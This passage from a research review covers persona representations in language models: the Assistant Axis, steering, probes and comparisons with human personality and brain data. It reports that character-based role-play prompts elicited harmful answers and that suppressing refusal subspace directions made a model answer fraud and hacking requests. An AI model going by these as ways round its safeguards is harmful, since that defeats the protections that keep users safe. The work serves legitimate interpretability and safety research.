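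In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model than the one in the main study, the first principal component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from others, and the default assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the assistant axis by subtraction, since PCA may not produce an assistant component in every model.

In the three main models, the default assistant was close to one end of the first component and closer to the middle of each of the next nine. On a scale where the lowest-scoring role on each component is 0 and the highest is 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. PCA did not guarantee this result, because the researchers computed the components without the default assistant's answers.

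The team repeated the analysis with 240 traits, subtracting answers written to avoid each trait from answers written to show it, as Chen and colleagues had done. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. The first component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. Its loadings correlated above 0.81 between models. The correlations for the first three components were all at least 0.70, so the later components were more similar across models for traits than for roles.

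This result supports the assistant interpretation, but people also generally admire calmness and conscientiousness. The component could reflect a general difference between steady and volatile behaviour, with the assistant at one end because its developers trained it to be steady. Comparing the component with human ratings of the same traits can help show how ordinary this arrangement is.

The role results are a reason not to equate the axis with valence. An angel and a demon were about equally far from Qwen's default assistant, although playing the demon led to more harmful answers. Position on the axis therefore reflects how far a character is from the assistant more than whether it is good or bad.

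### Steering along the axis

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour or is only correlated with it. The researchers added a multiple of the Assistant Axis to the activations at a middle layer for every token while the model wrote its answer.

In one test, models answered questions such as "What is your name?" while assigned one of 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as debugger or lawyer. Without steering, they usually answered as an AI that could help with legal or programming matters. Steering them away from the assistant made them take on the roles more fully. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name and developer, but when steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally.

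Stronger steering made Gemma and Llama write in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role. When steered further, Qwen in the role of a debugger wrote about praying to the god of the code. The far end of the axis therefore includes a particular style as well as the absence of the assistant. Many of the characters probably share this style, since the axis is defined by their average.

The other test used 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a character likely to supply them, such as an extremist. They produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced this rate, and the model often gave harmless advice instead of refusing. Steering away raised the rate slightly. Another language model judged the answers and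 agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axes found in their chat versions. They had each model continue openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models wrote more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the training text, and later acquires associations such as being an AI.

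Constant steering may make a model less capable, so the researchers also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only when its position along the axis falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, capping moves an activation at 3 by 2 in the assistant direction and leaves an activation at 6 unchanged. Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping along the first component worked less well, which is another reason to distinguish the two directions.

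These steering experiments provide stronger causal evidence than brain studies can offer for power or valence, but they apply most directly to the Assistant Axis. The researchers did not steer along the second and third components in the same way, and they say such experiments would be needed to understand those directions more rigorously.

### Persona coordinates as inputs to probes

If persona space captures something general about behaviour, positions in it should help to recognise that behaviour in new settings. Mahadik and Skapars tested this with deception and sycophancy in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise something, such as a deceptive answer, from a model's activations. Probes often do badly on new datasets because they may have learned the topic or format of their training data.

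The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B. For deception, they gave it eight characters who withhold information (such as a spin doctor), seven who disclose it (such as a whistleblower), and the default assistant. For sycophancy, they used five flattering characters, five critical ones, and the default. They averaged the activations over the answer tokens and ran PCA on the character vectors. The first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones, with the default assistant near the harmless group.

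The first component's separation of the two groups is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen groups that were opposed. Their test on ten other datasets is more informative. An answer's position on the first component distinguished deceptive or sycophantic answers in these datasets to a useful degree, even though the researchers had not trained a classifier on them. They then trained probes using only an answer's positions on the first three components. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, these probes did better than probes trained on the full activations for most pairs of datasets. They sometimes did worse when the training and test answers came from the same dataset.

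Losses of this kind are expected when most of the activation vector is discarded. Details that help within one dataset, such as its typical wording, are often misleading in another. Reducing thousands of numbers to three by any method might also improve generalisation, because a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to overfit datasets of only 84 to 599 training examples. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared persona components with random directions and with components computed from the datasets themselves. They conclude that persona vectors are a useful starting point for probes.

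The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Probes transferred well within each group and poorly between them, so sycophancy may be more than one behaviour. The study covers only two small models, and adding more characters did not steadily improve the results. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the groups reflect distinct personas in the model or result from how they built the axis.

### A subspace for each persona

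Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis each represent one quality with one direction. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) argue that a single direction misses finer parts of a persona. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B mathematics problems with and without an added instruction, such as to use emoji, and trained a classifier on the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds of input. They then removed the direction the classifier used from the activations and trained a new classifier on what remained, repeating this until the classifiers did no better than chance. The removed directions form the persona's subspace.

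Their six personas were using emoji, writing in capitals, responding as an Indian assistant, responding in Chinese, refusing to answer and being frustrated. Each subspace had 18 to 23 directions in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

These counts are compatible with the four to 19 components that Lu and colleagues found, because Malik and ElSherief counted directions that reveal whether one persona is present, while Lu and colleagues counted directions along which hundreds of characters differ. Malik and ElSherief's counts may also overstate how many distinct parts a persona has. If an instruction shifts activations by (1, 0) but a classifier estimates the direction as (0.8, 0.6), removing the estimated direction leaves a shift of (0.36, −0.48), which is 60% as long as the original. The next classifier will find this remaining shift and add a second direction to the count, even though the instruction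 shifted activations along only one.

The later directions still affected behaviour. As the researchers amplified more directions of Llama's emoji subspace, the average number of emoji per answer rose from 9.5 to 13.5, so the first direction accounted for most of the effect. Refusal was less concentrated in a single direction. After the researchers suppressed a few directions, the model answered many harmful requests about fraud and hacking, but they had to suppress more before it answered requests involving physical harm or harassment.

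Scaling a whole subspace often changed behaviour more than adding a single vector. Scaling Llama's emoji subspace down lowered the emoji score by 54% and scaling it up raised the score by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for a single difference vector. But the single vector suppressed refusal more, by 22% compared with 4% for the subspace.

Malik and ElSherief also ran PCA on the average activations for the six personas. They interpret the first component as behaviour, with refusal and frustration at opposite ends. The second separates Chinese from Indian identity, and the third separates emoji from capitals. None of these is an assistant axis. The researchers chose two behavioural, two identity and two stylistic personas, and each component contrasts the two personas of one type. Six points can differ along at most five directions, so this arrangement reflects the choice of personas more than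 how language models organise characters in general.

### How the roles, the filter and the averaging shape the result

The choice of roles affects the principal components found in language models, just as the choice of celebrities or mental states does in brain studies. Lu and colleagues' list mixes professions with ghosts and swarms, which gave PCA plenty of variance to capture in a component that separates ordinary roles from fantastical ones. A list of 275 professions could not have produced that component in the same form. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies a similar method to 75 social roles that the researchers graded from micro to macro. It tests whether the first component follows that grading rather than assuming it does, a sensible precaution for any list built around a theory.

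The Assistant Axis depends less on the choice of roles than the components do. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). However, the 30 roles were sampled from the same list, with its mixture of professions and fantasy roles, so the result doesn't show how a different kind of list would affect the axis.

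The language of the prompts mattered much more. When Yoo and colleagues translated the same roles and questions into 30 other languages, the resulting axes had cosine similarities with the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of this difference, because two runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Correcting for noise in both languages, with the same formula brain researchers use, raises 0.378 only to about 0.41. A language model did the translations and no person checked them, so poor translation may account for some of the difference. Even so, the model is unlikely to have a single assistant direction for every language.

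The filter probably strengthens the first component. The 463 role vectors in Qwen came from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles supplied both a fully and a somewhat role-played version, as did at least 173 roles in Gemma and 102 in Llama. By the judge's definition, the two versions differ in whether the model still identifies itself as an AI, so including both adds variance along a direction that is likely to resemble the Assistant Axis. Running PCA on only the fully role-played vectors would show how much the first component depends on these pairs. The filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the trait analysis had no such pairs and still put assistant-like traits at one end.

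The filter can also remove different amounts of data in different conditions. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, the judge accepted 82% of answers as fully role-played in languages that are common on the web, but only 38% in rare ones. The trends across languages remained without the filter, which is good evidence that it did not create them.

Averaging over a role's answers removes most of what is specific to one question or sentence, so the dimensions describe typical characters rather than moment-to-moment changes. Averaging also mixes the character with its writing style. A bard's answers contain poetic words, and the activations at those words will differ from the activations at an analyst's words, whichever character the model is playing. The result from Gemma's base model fits this concern, because that model produced nearly the same components when it only processed the answers. The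 scenarios in the experiments on mental states raise a similar problem.

Researchers also disagree about which tokens to average. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes using all the tokens of the prompt, all the tokens of the answer, or only the last token of the prompt. Malik and ElSherief averaged over the input, which includes the persona instruction, so their vectors partly represent reading an instruction instead of acting on it. In their tests with emoji, this average gave stronger control than the last token or the instruction alone. Mahadik and Skapars, who averaged over answers, report early signs that other choices might transfer better between datasets.

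Lu and colleagues centred the role vectors by subtracting their mean, which removed whatever every character shares, and some of that may come from the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looks for this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that produce the assistant's typical traits were active in about 82% of samples on average when the model answered as itself, and in 57% when it played other characters. Every character had at least some of these features active almost all the time. A model that plays a pirate may therefore still be largely the assistant, even though the pirate's vector is far from the assistant's in persona space.

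## Tests of whether language models arrange traits as people do

Lu and colleagues built their maps of characters and traits from the models' activations alone, so the maps can't show whether people would arrange the traits the same way. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared how people and one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, arrange 385 traits.

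### 385 traits in people and in a model

The human data came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters, such as Hermione Granger, on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. Volunteers had given 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. Geng and colleagues removed scales about matters such as age, looks and occupation, and scales on which few characters scored near either end. That left 414 scales and 2,000 characters.

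They averaged each character's ratings on each scale, typically 26 ratings, and then correlated every pair of scales across the characters. If people mostly rate the same characters as kind and generous, those two scales have a high correlation. The resulting table of correlations is highly reliable, since tables built from two random halves of the quiz sessions correlated at 0.998.

For Qwen, the researchers adapted Chen and colleagues' method for finding persona vectors. Another language model wrote ten situations for each scale. Qwen then described what it would do in each situation while playing each of the five characters rated highest on the scale and the five rated lowest. One was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers, and the researchers kept only those that clearly showed the intended end of the scale.

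For each scale, the researchers subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other, which gave a vector of 3,584 numbers. Qwen produced enough clear answers for 385 scales. The correlations between these scales' vectors formed a second table, which the researchers could compare with the human one.

A Mantel test correlated the tables over all 73,920 pairs of scales, then applied the shuffling test used in representational similarity analysis. The correlation was 0.765, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to that value. With this many pairs, even a weak resemblance would be significant, so the size of the correlation is more informative than the p-value. The tables share about 59% of their variance (0.765 squared).

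Most individual scales also matched well, with a median correlation of 0.80 between a scale's row in one table and its row in the other. The correlation was highest for empath–psychopath, at 0.92, but only 0.10 for Coke–Pepsi and slightly negative for activist–nonpartisan.

### Character names, synonyms and the direction of the scales

The human ratings influenced the model's vectors, because they determined which characters the model played. Only 877 characters filled roughly 3,850 places, so each was used for about four scales on average. If Baelish represents both cunning and disloyalty, for example, both vectors will include whatever is typical of his speech, which will make them more alike. The researchers tested other prompts on the 220 scales that worked with every kind of prompt.

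| Prompt | Usable scales, out of 402 | Harmful ends lost, out of 54 | Correlation with people on 220 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0 | 0.775 |

The trait-only figure is lower but still substantial, and it is the cleanest evidence that the model's own arrangement of traits resembles people's, because no human ratings went into the prompts. The researchers added the characters because Qwen often failed to act out harmful traits when given only the trait word, which they attribute to its safety training.

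Near-synonyms could also inflate the match, since a model could get pairs such as "cheery" and "sunny" right from word meaning alone. When Geng and colleagues grouped scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable and removed every pair within a group, the correlation fell only to 0.708.

The direction of the scales may matter more. A scale can run from cold to warm or from warm to cold, and the choice is arbitrary, but reversing it changes the sign of all its correlations. The table below shows invented correlations among four scales, A to D, which all initially run from bad to good.

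| Pair | People | Model | People, C and D reversed | Model, C and D reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AC | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| AD | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| BD | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| CD | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At first, the model's correlations are unrelated to people's (r = 0). After the reversal they match almost perfectly (r = 0.98), although nobody's opinion of any character has changed. The match now reflects the model's grouping of good traits together and bad traits together.

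Some of the quiz's scales end with the more desirable trait and others with the less desirable one. As expected from this mixture, the average similarity between Qwen's trait vectors is close to zero. Some of the 0.765 correlation therefore probably reflects a broad distinction between good and bad traits. One could measure how much by turning every scale so that its more desirable end comes last, then repeating the Mantel test.

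### Two large components and a long tail

In a PCA of the 385 vectors, the first component explained 37% of the variance and the second explained 22%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise lie along the first, which Geng and colleagues interpret as intellectual competence. Warm–cold, cruel–kind and joyful–miserable lie along the second, which they interpret as social warmth. The two components resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan found in 1968, although Geng and colleagues did not build either axis into their method.

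Two components do not capture all the variance in the space. The participation ratio is 5.16, but it would be about 1.9 if those two components held all the variance in the same proportions. It takes 21 components to reach 90% of the variance. When the researchers removed the competence component from every vector, the remaining structure still correlated with the human table at 0.61, so the model's table and people's agree on more than how competent a character is.

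A stricter comparison with people would run PCA on the human ratings of the same 385 scales and measure how closely the components match.

Like the role vectors, the competence component may partly represent writing style, since one of its strongest scales is small vocabulary–big vocabulary. It also resembles the trait component that Lu and colleagues found, which has methodical and conscientious at the end near the assistant. A model trained to give precise, factual answers might well separate characters along this dimension more than people do.

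### Characters recognised from their dialogue

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the vectors work on text that Qwen did not write. They collected at least 300 words of quoted dialogue for each of 256 characters whom Qwen had not played. They fed each character's lines to Qwen, averaged the activations, and correlated the average with every trait vector. This gave each character 385 scores to compare with people's ratings.

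The correlations had a median of 0.33 and were positive for 95% of the characters. On the 195 scales where the two tables agreed best, the median was 0.40, and the correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was 0.77.

The method failed for some characters. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, scored −0.51 because the model gave him a cold, self-interested profile, which fits his blunt lines but not the warm friend people remember. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious. Denny Crane, a declining lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks so confidently that his profile came out focused and precise. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method detects how a character talks, which in fiction can differ from what the character is like.

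Their significance test shuffled the traits and not the characters, so it doesn't show how specific each profile is to its character. If most characters in the quiz are brave and interesting, one generic profile would correlate positively with nearly all of them. Comparing each profile with the right character's ratings and with the other characters' ratings, as Thornton and colleagues did for celebrities' brain patterns, would measure this specificity. A generic profile can't be the whole explanation, because the characters that matched well include both heroes and villains. The model may also have recognised famous lines and drawn on what it had learned about the character. Using dialogue from unpublished scripts would rule that out.

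### Warmth and competence in the people who write messages

When a language model processes a person's text, its activations may carry something like an impression of the writer. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for patterns of warmth and competence in the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They call these patterns "artificial impressions" as an analogy, and don't claim that the models actively form impressions.

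Asking the models directly for their impression of a user did not work well. Each model wrote messages that a user with given traits, such as friendly and lazy, might send. When the researchers presented a message as the user's own, the models' impressions were nearly always favourable and matched the original warmth trait only 48% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models did better when asked about the author of a text in the third person, matching warmth 62% to 81% of the time and competence 60% to 65%.

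Linear probes trained on the activations did even better. Each model wrote about 275,000 messages, and the best probes recovered the original traits with accuracies of 80% to 90% for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. At most layers, the probes also beat classifiers based on word counts, which worked much better for warmth than for competence, probably because messages convey competence more through style than vocabulary.

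The probes' labels came from the models' own writing, so high accuracy only shows that the activations contain whatever the model put into the messages. To test whether people see the same traits, Deas and McKeown gave four people pairs of messages and asked which writer seemed warmer or more competent. Their choices agreed with the original traits at a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four were language researchers, and they judged only messages written by models.

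The probes' scores also reflected a stereotype found in human impressions. In Llama 3.1 8B, tweets in African American Language, the variety of English associated with most African Americans, scored lower than tweets in the English typical of white Americans, especially for competence. The gap remained when the researchers compared versions of the same texts in the two varieties.

When the models responded to 2,000 real users, higher warmth and competence scores went with answers that another model rated as better, and lower competence scores went with more hedging. These are correlations, so the impressions may not have caused the differences. The study also can't show that warmth and competence are the main dimensions of such impressions, because the researchers chose them in advance.

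People do not agree closely when they rate competence. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had people rate what 1,633 sentences, mostly social media posts, expressed about politicians and social groups. Agreement among raters (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.60 for trust and 0.50 for sociability, but only 0.30 for competence. GPT-4o, the best of the six language models they prompted, gave the same score as people on a seven-point scale 43% of the time for trust and 34% for competence. Models may match people less well on competence partly because the human ratings are inconsistent.

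### Judgements about what has a mind

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2026), a preprint, appears to contradict the close match that Geng and colleagues found. It argues that language models imitate human judgements about minds while their underlying representations differ from people's. The researchers inferred these representations from patterns in a model's ratings, as psychologists infer dimensions from questionnaires, and did not use its activations.

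According to the *Supporting Information for Machine Theory of Mind*, the study collected ratings from 0 to 7 of 16 agents (humans, animals, machines, organisations and supernatural beings) on 65 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or telling right from wrong. It asked each of the 1,040 questions 178 times, for a total of 185,120 ratings. The first component explained 57% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A fourth was also larger than expected by chance.

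The preprint reports that the model's ratings had a recognisably human overall structure, but a compressed one, with capacities less clearly separated than in human ratings. Some groupings also changed when the researchers used a broader set of capacities. One of these was the division between affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction, which *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* had found in people.

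The format of the questions could explain some of the differences, as it did between the studies by Weisman and colleagues and by Gray, Gray and Wegner. The model rated one agent on one capacity at a time and never compared two agents. Repeating a question 178 times also measures how consistent one model is, whereas a human average combines people with different opinions. The preprint and the study by Geng and colleagues are therefore compatible. They cover different judgements, and only the study by Geng and colleagues examined activations.

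### How emotion concepts are arranged

Several groups have studied how models internally represent mental states, mostly emotions. Anthropic's researchers extracted vectors for 171 emotion concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the main axes were valence and arousal, and the vectors influenced the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), links these findings to training that pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics.

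Other researchers have repeated the analysis on openly available models. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) applied PCA to vectors for the same number of emotions in six Gemma 2 models. An emotion's position on the first component correlated with human ratings of its valence at between 0.71 and 0.78, compared with 0.81 for Claude. These figures cover only the 45 emotions for which psychologists had published ratings in 1977. Arousal fitted less well in every Gemma model. A linear map fitted from one model's vectors to another's could also predict the positions of emotions left out of the fitting, so the models share much of their arrangement.

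Assistant training is not necessary for this structure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found much the same geometry in a Gemma model trained only to predict text. The first component explained 27% of the variance, and the next two explained nearly equal shares, 13.4% and 11.6%. Arousal seems to be spread over those two, which may be why no single component matches it well.

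Higher correlations in this literature do not always mean a closer match to people. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but these are with the model's own ratings of the emotions. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) instead used human valence and arousal scores for words, and found that the model's emotion spaces correlated significantly with both. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the arrangement of emotions may also curve in ways that straight axes miss.

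These results fit the human finding that valence is a leading dimension of mental states. They test the 3d Mind Model only weakly, because they cover only emotions, as Skerry and Saxe's stories do, and the comparisons used valence and arousal, not social impact. A list of mental states that included planning, exhaustion and curiosity would allow a direct comparison with Tamir and colleagues' 60 states.

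### Comparisons with brain activity

A search found no studies that compare a persona space with brain activity for the same people. A few studies make only part of this comparison.

The study closest to such a test is *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), which used features from a language model's activations to predict responses to language in individual voxels. One group of voxels responded to content about people. In the five participants who had more than three such voxels, 80.3% of these voxels fell in the area where the mentalizing region of the left temporoparietal junction usually lies. The researchers did not locate that region separately in each participant, so they don't claim that the voxels belong to it. The result concerns text about people in general and does not show whether the model and the brain treat the same pairs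 of people as similar.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) used a larger set of items. AI models made millions of choices about which of three emotional videos was the odd one out, and the researchers built a 30-dimensional space from each model's choices. The paper reports that the space from a model that processes video as well as text predicted activity in people's emotion networks better than human ratings of the videos did. The space came from the model's choices rather than its activations, and the brain activity was the viewers' response to the videos rather than their thoughts about somebody else's feelings. The model's space may also have predicted better only because millions of choices are less noisy than the available human ratings. Collecting as many odd-one-out choices from people would test this.

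Results from films have been less encouraging for mentalizing regions. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) used ratings by two models and by people of how much each scene involves other people's thoughts to predict viewers' brain responses. The results from model and human ratings agreed most consistently in a region near the brain's motion-processing area. They also agreed in part of the posterior cingulate cortex for one model but not the other.

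High correlations with human data can be weak evidence that a model has become more like people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) re-examined the claim that Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, had become more similar to the human brain. Several general-purpose models produced activation patterns for brain regions that correlated with human fMRI data at above 0.9 without being trained to do so. A study of persona spaces would need similar controls, including an ordinary text model and a list of the characters' occupations.

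Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes unpublished work that ran similar experiments on people and models. Twenty-three volunteers in a scanner talked to partners labelled as human or AI, though all the partners were AI, and Llama 2 13B held conversations under the same labels. The labels changed 17 of 23 measures of the model's language but only 4 in people, and some changes went in opposite directions. An experiment with the same structure could replace the two labels with 60 named people.

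### Whether both sides inherit the structure of language

Geng and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that the structure of personality impressions is latent in language. Qwen learned from text, so it could have picked up the structure only from how people write about one another. They expect any capable system trained on human language to develop similar axes, but they tested only one model.

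This explanation fits much of the evidence. Thornton, Wolf and colleagues found the three dimensions of mental states in word embeddings from many languages, and the base Gemma model developed a valence axis from text prediction alone. Language probably influenced the human ratings too. A volunteer who has never seen Baelish act generously or stingily can still guess where he falls on stingy–generous because he is cunning and cold. The correlation between the scales would then partly reflect associations between the words. The quiz results are also public, so Qwen's training text may have included some of them.

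A rival explanation is that people and language models arrange traits alike because both reflect how traits occur together in the world. If kind people really are more generous, people will notice this and write about it, and models will learn it from what they write. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* gives a similar example from vision. Language-model embeddings of scene captions predicted responses across higher visual areas of the brain while volunteers looked at the scenes, probably because both reflected what was in the scenes.

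Inheritance from language is less convincing for the mentalizing network. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports brain scans of 43 people as they followed stories, dialogues, silent films and an explanatory text. The network tracked material about minds whether or not it contained words, and tracked the explanatory text only weakly. Alcalá-López and colleagues had also found no match with GPT-2 in the medial prefrontal and medial parietal regions. Neither result is decisive, because adults who watch a silent film have spent decades learning words for what they see, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

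Word meanings can be removed statistically. Researchers could build a third table of similarities between the 385 scales from simple word embeddings and check how much of the match it explains. Suppose that people's table and the model's each correlated with this table at 0.8. Their correlation of 0.77 would then shrink to

(0.77 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.36

If the value were 0.88 instead of 0.8, nothing would remain. A large remainder would mean that the model and people share something beyond the tendency of certain words to occur in similar contexts. A small remainder would be harder to interpret, because word use also reflects the world.

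A stronger test would be to train small models on text in which warm characters are usually incompetent, and see whether the trait vectors change accordingly. If they do, the structure comes from the text rather than from how such networks learn.

The equivalent experiment with people would show two groups of volunteers silent films of strangers. In one group's films, warm strangers would tend to be competent, and in the other's they would tend to be incompetent. If the brain patterns followed what each group had seen, experience would be shaping the space. If both groups' patterns kept the usual arrangement, the volunteers would be relying on associations they already had, and language would be one likely source. Testing children who have not yet learned many trait words could help separate the effect of language from that of other earlier experience, though they are difficult to scan.

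## What the comparison between brains and models can show

Geng and colleagues found that Qwen arranges traits much as people do, and Thornton and Mitchell found that ratings of traits help predict the brain's patterns for famous people. Together, these findings don't establish that brains and language models represent people in the same way, because the studies used different tasks, items and kinds of evidence. A position in the space may also mean something different in a model than in a brain.

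### Thinking about a person and speaking as one

Thornton and Mitchell's volunteers made judgments about other people, such as whether Bill Nye would like to learn karate, while Lu and colleagues' models answered as the characters they were playing. Language models can also do tasks closer to the volunteers' task.

| What the model does | Study | Closest human task |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a character's dialogue | Geng and colleagues | Watching a familiar character in a new scene |
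| Reads a user's messages | Deas and McKeown | Forming an impression of someone in conversation |
| Tells a story about a character | *Many Are My Names* | Imagining a friend at the beach |
| Answers as a character | Lu and colleagues | Acting a part |

Playing a character requires knowledge about that character. To answer as a hermit, a model has to predict what a hermit would say, much as Hassabis and colleagues' volunteers predicted how an invented character would react to spilling a drink. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a similar case in which Roberta, a Dungeons & Dragons player, plays an intolerant queen. Roberta's beliefs about how the queen tends to behave guide what she does in the game.

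When Roberta plays the queen, she also wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy herself, which the queen does not. A brain scan taken while she played would reflect a mixture of her idea of the queen, her own aims and the effort of staying in character. The vector for a role that a model plays probably contains a similar mixture.

*Many Are My Names* compared role-play with storytelling in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or told a story. Features that produce the assistant's typical traits were often active in the role-played answers, but in no more than 2.2% of stories. This is some evidence that the model keeps much more of the assistant when playing a role than when telling a story, which would make storytelling the closer match to thinking about someone else. However, the stories had different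 characters from the role-play, so some of the difference may come from the characters themselves.

### Whether directions transfer between tasks

The choice of task would matter less if the same directions were active when a model reads about a character and when it plays one. Geng and colleagues' test on dialogue suggests that the directions are partly the same, since vectors from answers Qwen gave in character also worked on lines it only read, though less well.

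In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin report a small experiment in which a conversation gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. In one version, they capped the model's activations along the Assistant Axis only while it was writing, which kept its answers close to the assistant end. While it read the user's messages, its position on the axis was nearly the same with and without the capping.

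Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during these turns. If so, a direction found by having a model play characters also applies to the person it is talking to, much as a brain's person space applies to other people. But the position on the axis may depend only on the wording of the messages. Researchers could test this by attributing the same message to different writers.

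*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses 275 role directions, extracted with Lu and colleagues' method, to score advice that a model reads. According to the paper, these scores measure neither how the model gives advice nor what it reports about its own character. The paper also does not control for the topic or length of the advice, so a high score for a role may partly reflect the topics such a character tends to discuss.

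*Persona Vectors in Games* comes closer to comparing self and other. It uses one procedure to construct vectors for a model's own altruism and for its expectations of other agents. The angle between matching vectors, such as those for being altruistic and expecting altruism, would indicate how similar the model's directions for itself and others are.

To match the brain data more directly, a model could judge Thornton and Mitchell's 60 celebrities against the same 12 statements, then play each celebrity. If the activations from the two tasks gave similar components, role-playing would be a reasonable substitute for thinking about someone.

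### Why different dimensions come first

Valence or warmth is among the leading dimensions in most of the human data, whereas the first component in Lu and colleagues' study separates evaluators and consultants from bards and ghosts. This difference could come from the choice of items, even if people and models represented characters identically.

Suppose that a system scores characters on two independent qualities, warmth and strangeness. Four public figures score 2, 2, −2 and −2 on warmth, and −3 on strangeness because they are all ordinary human beings. PCA would find one component, warmth. Now suppose that the same system scores a nurse, an auditor, an angel and a ghost:

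| Role | Warmth | Strangeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | −3 |
| Auditor | −1 | −3 |
| Angel | 1 | 3 |
| Ghost | −1 | 3 |

The variance is 1 for warmth and 9 for strangeness, so strangeness becomes the first component and explains 90% of the total, even though the system is the same and only the list has changed.

Real studies show the same sensitivity to items. In language models, for example, valence came first for emotions and competence for trait scales.

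The list may not be the whole explanation, because the default assistant was also very close to one end of Lu and colleagues' first component. The nearest human equivalent of the default assistant may be the self. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiment, one axis in the medial prefrontal cortex separated participants from their partners. But that axis concerned whom an event happened to, so it doesn't show that a person's own character is at one end of a space of other characters.

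The assistant end also includes some warmth. The traits closest to Lu and colleagues' default assistant included patient, generous and supportive in Llama, but calm and methodical in Gemma. If people compared the 275 roles and their first dimension also ran from consultants to ghosts, the choice of roles would probably account for most of the difference between the human and model dimensions. Extracting vectors for the 60 celebrities from a model would also test this explanation.

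### What steering can establish

Steering gives better evidence of cause and effect than fMRI patterns do, but almost any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output. *Many Are My Names* tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them, respectively, had a consistent effect in at least two of six groups of test answers. Most of these effects were vague and none brought out the assistant's traits, so the features that did bring out those traits had a more specific effect.

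Steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. The same researchers found that switching off a single feature rarely removed the behaviour it was linked to, probably because other features carried the same information.

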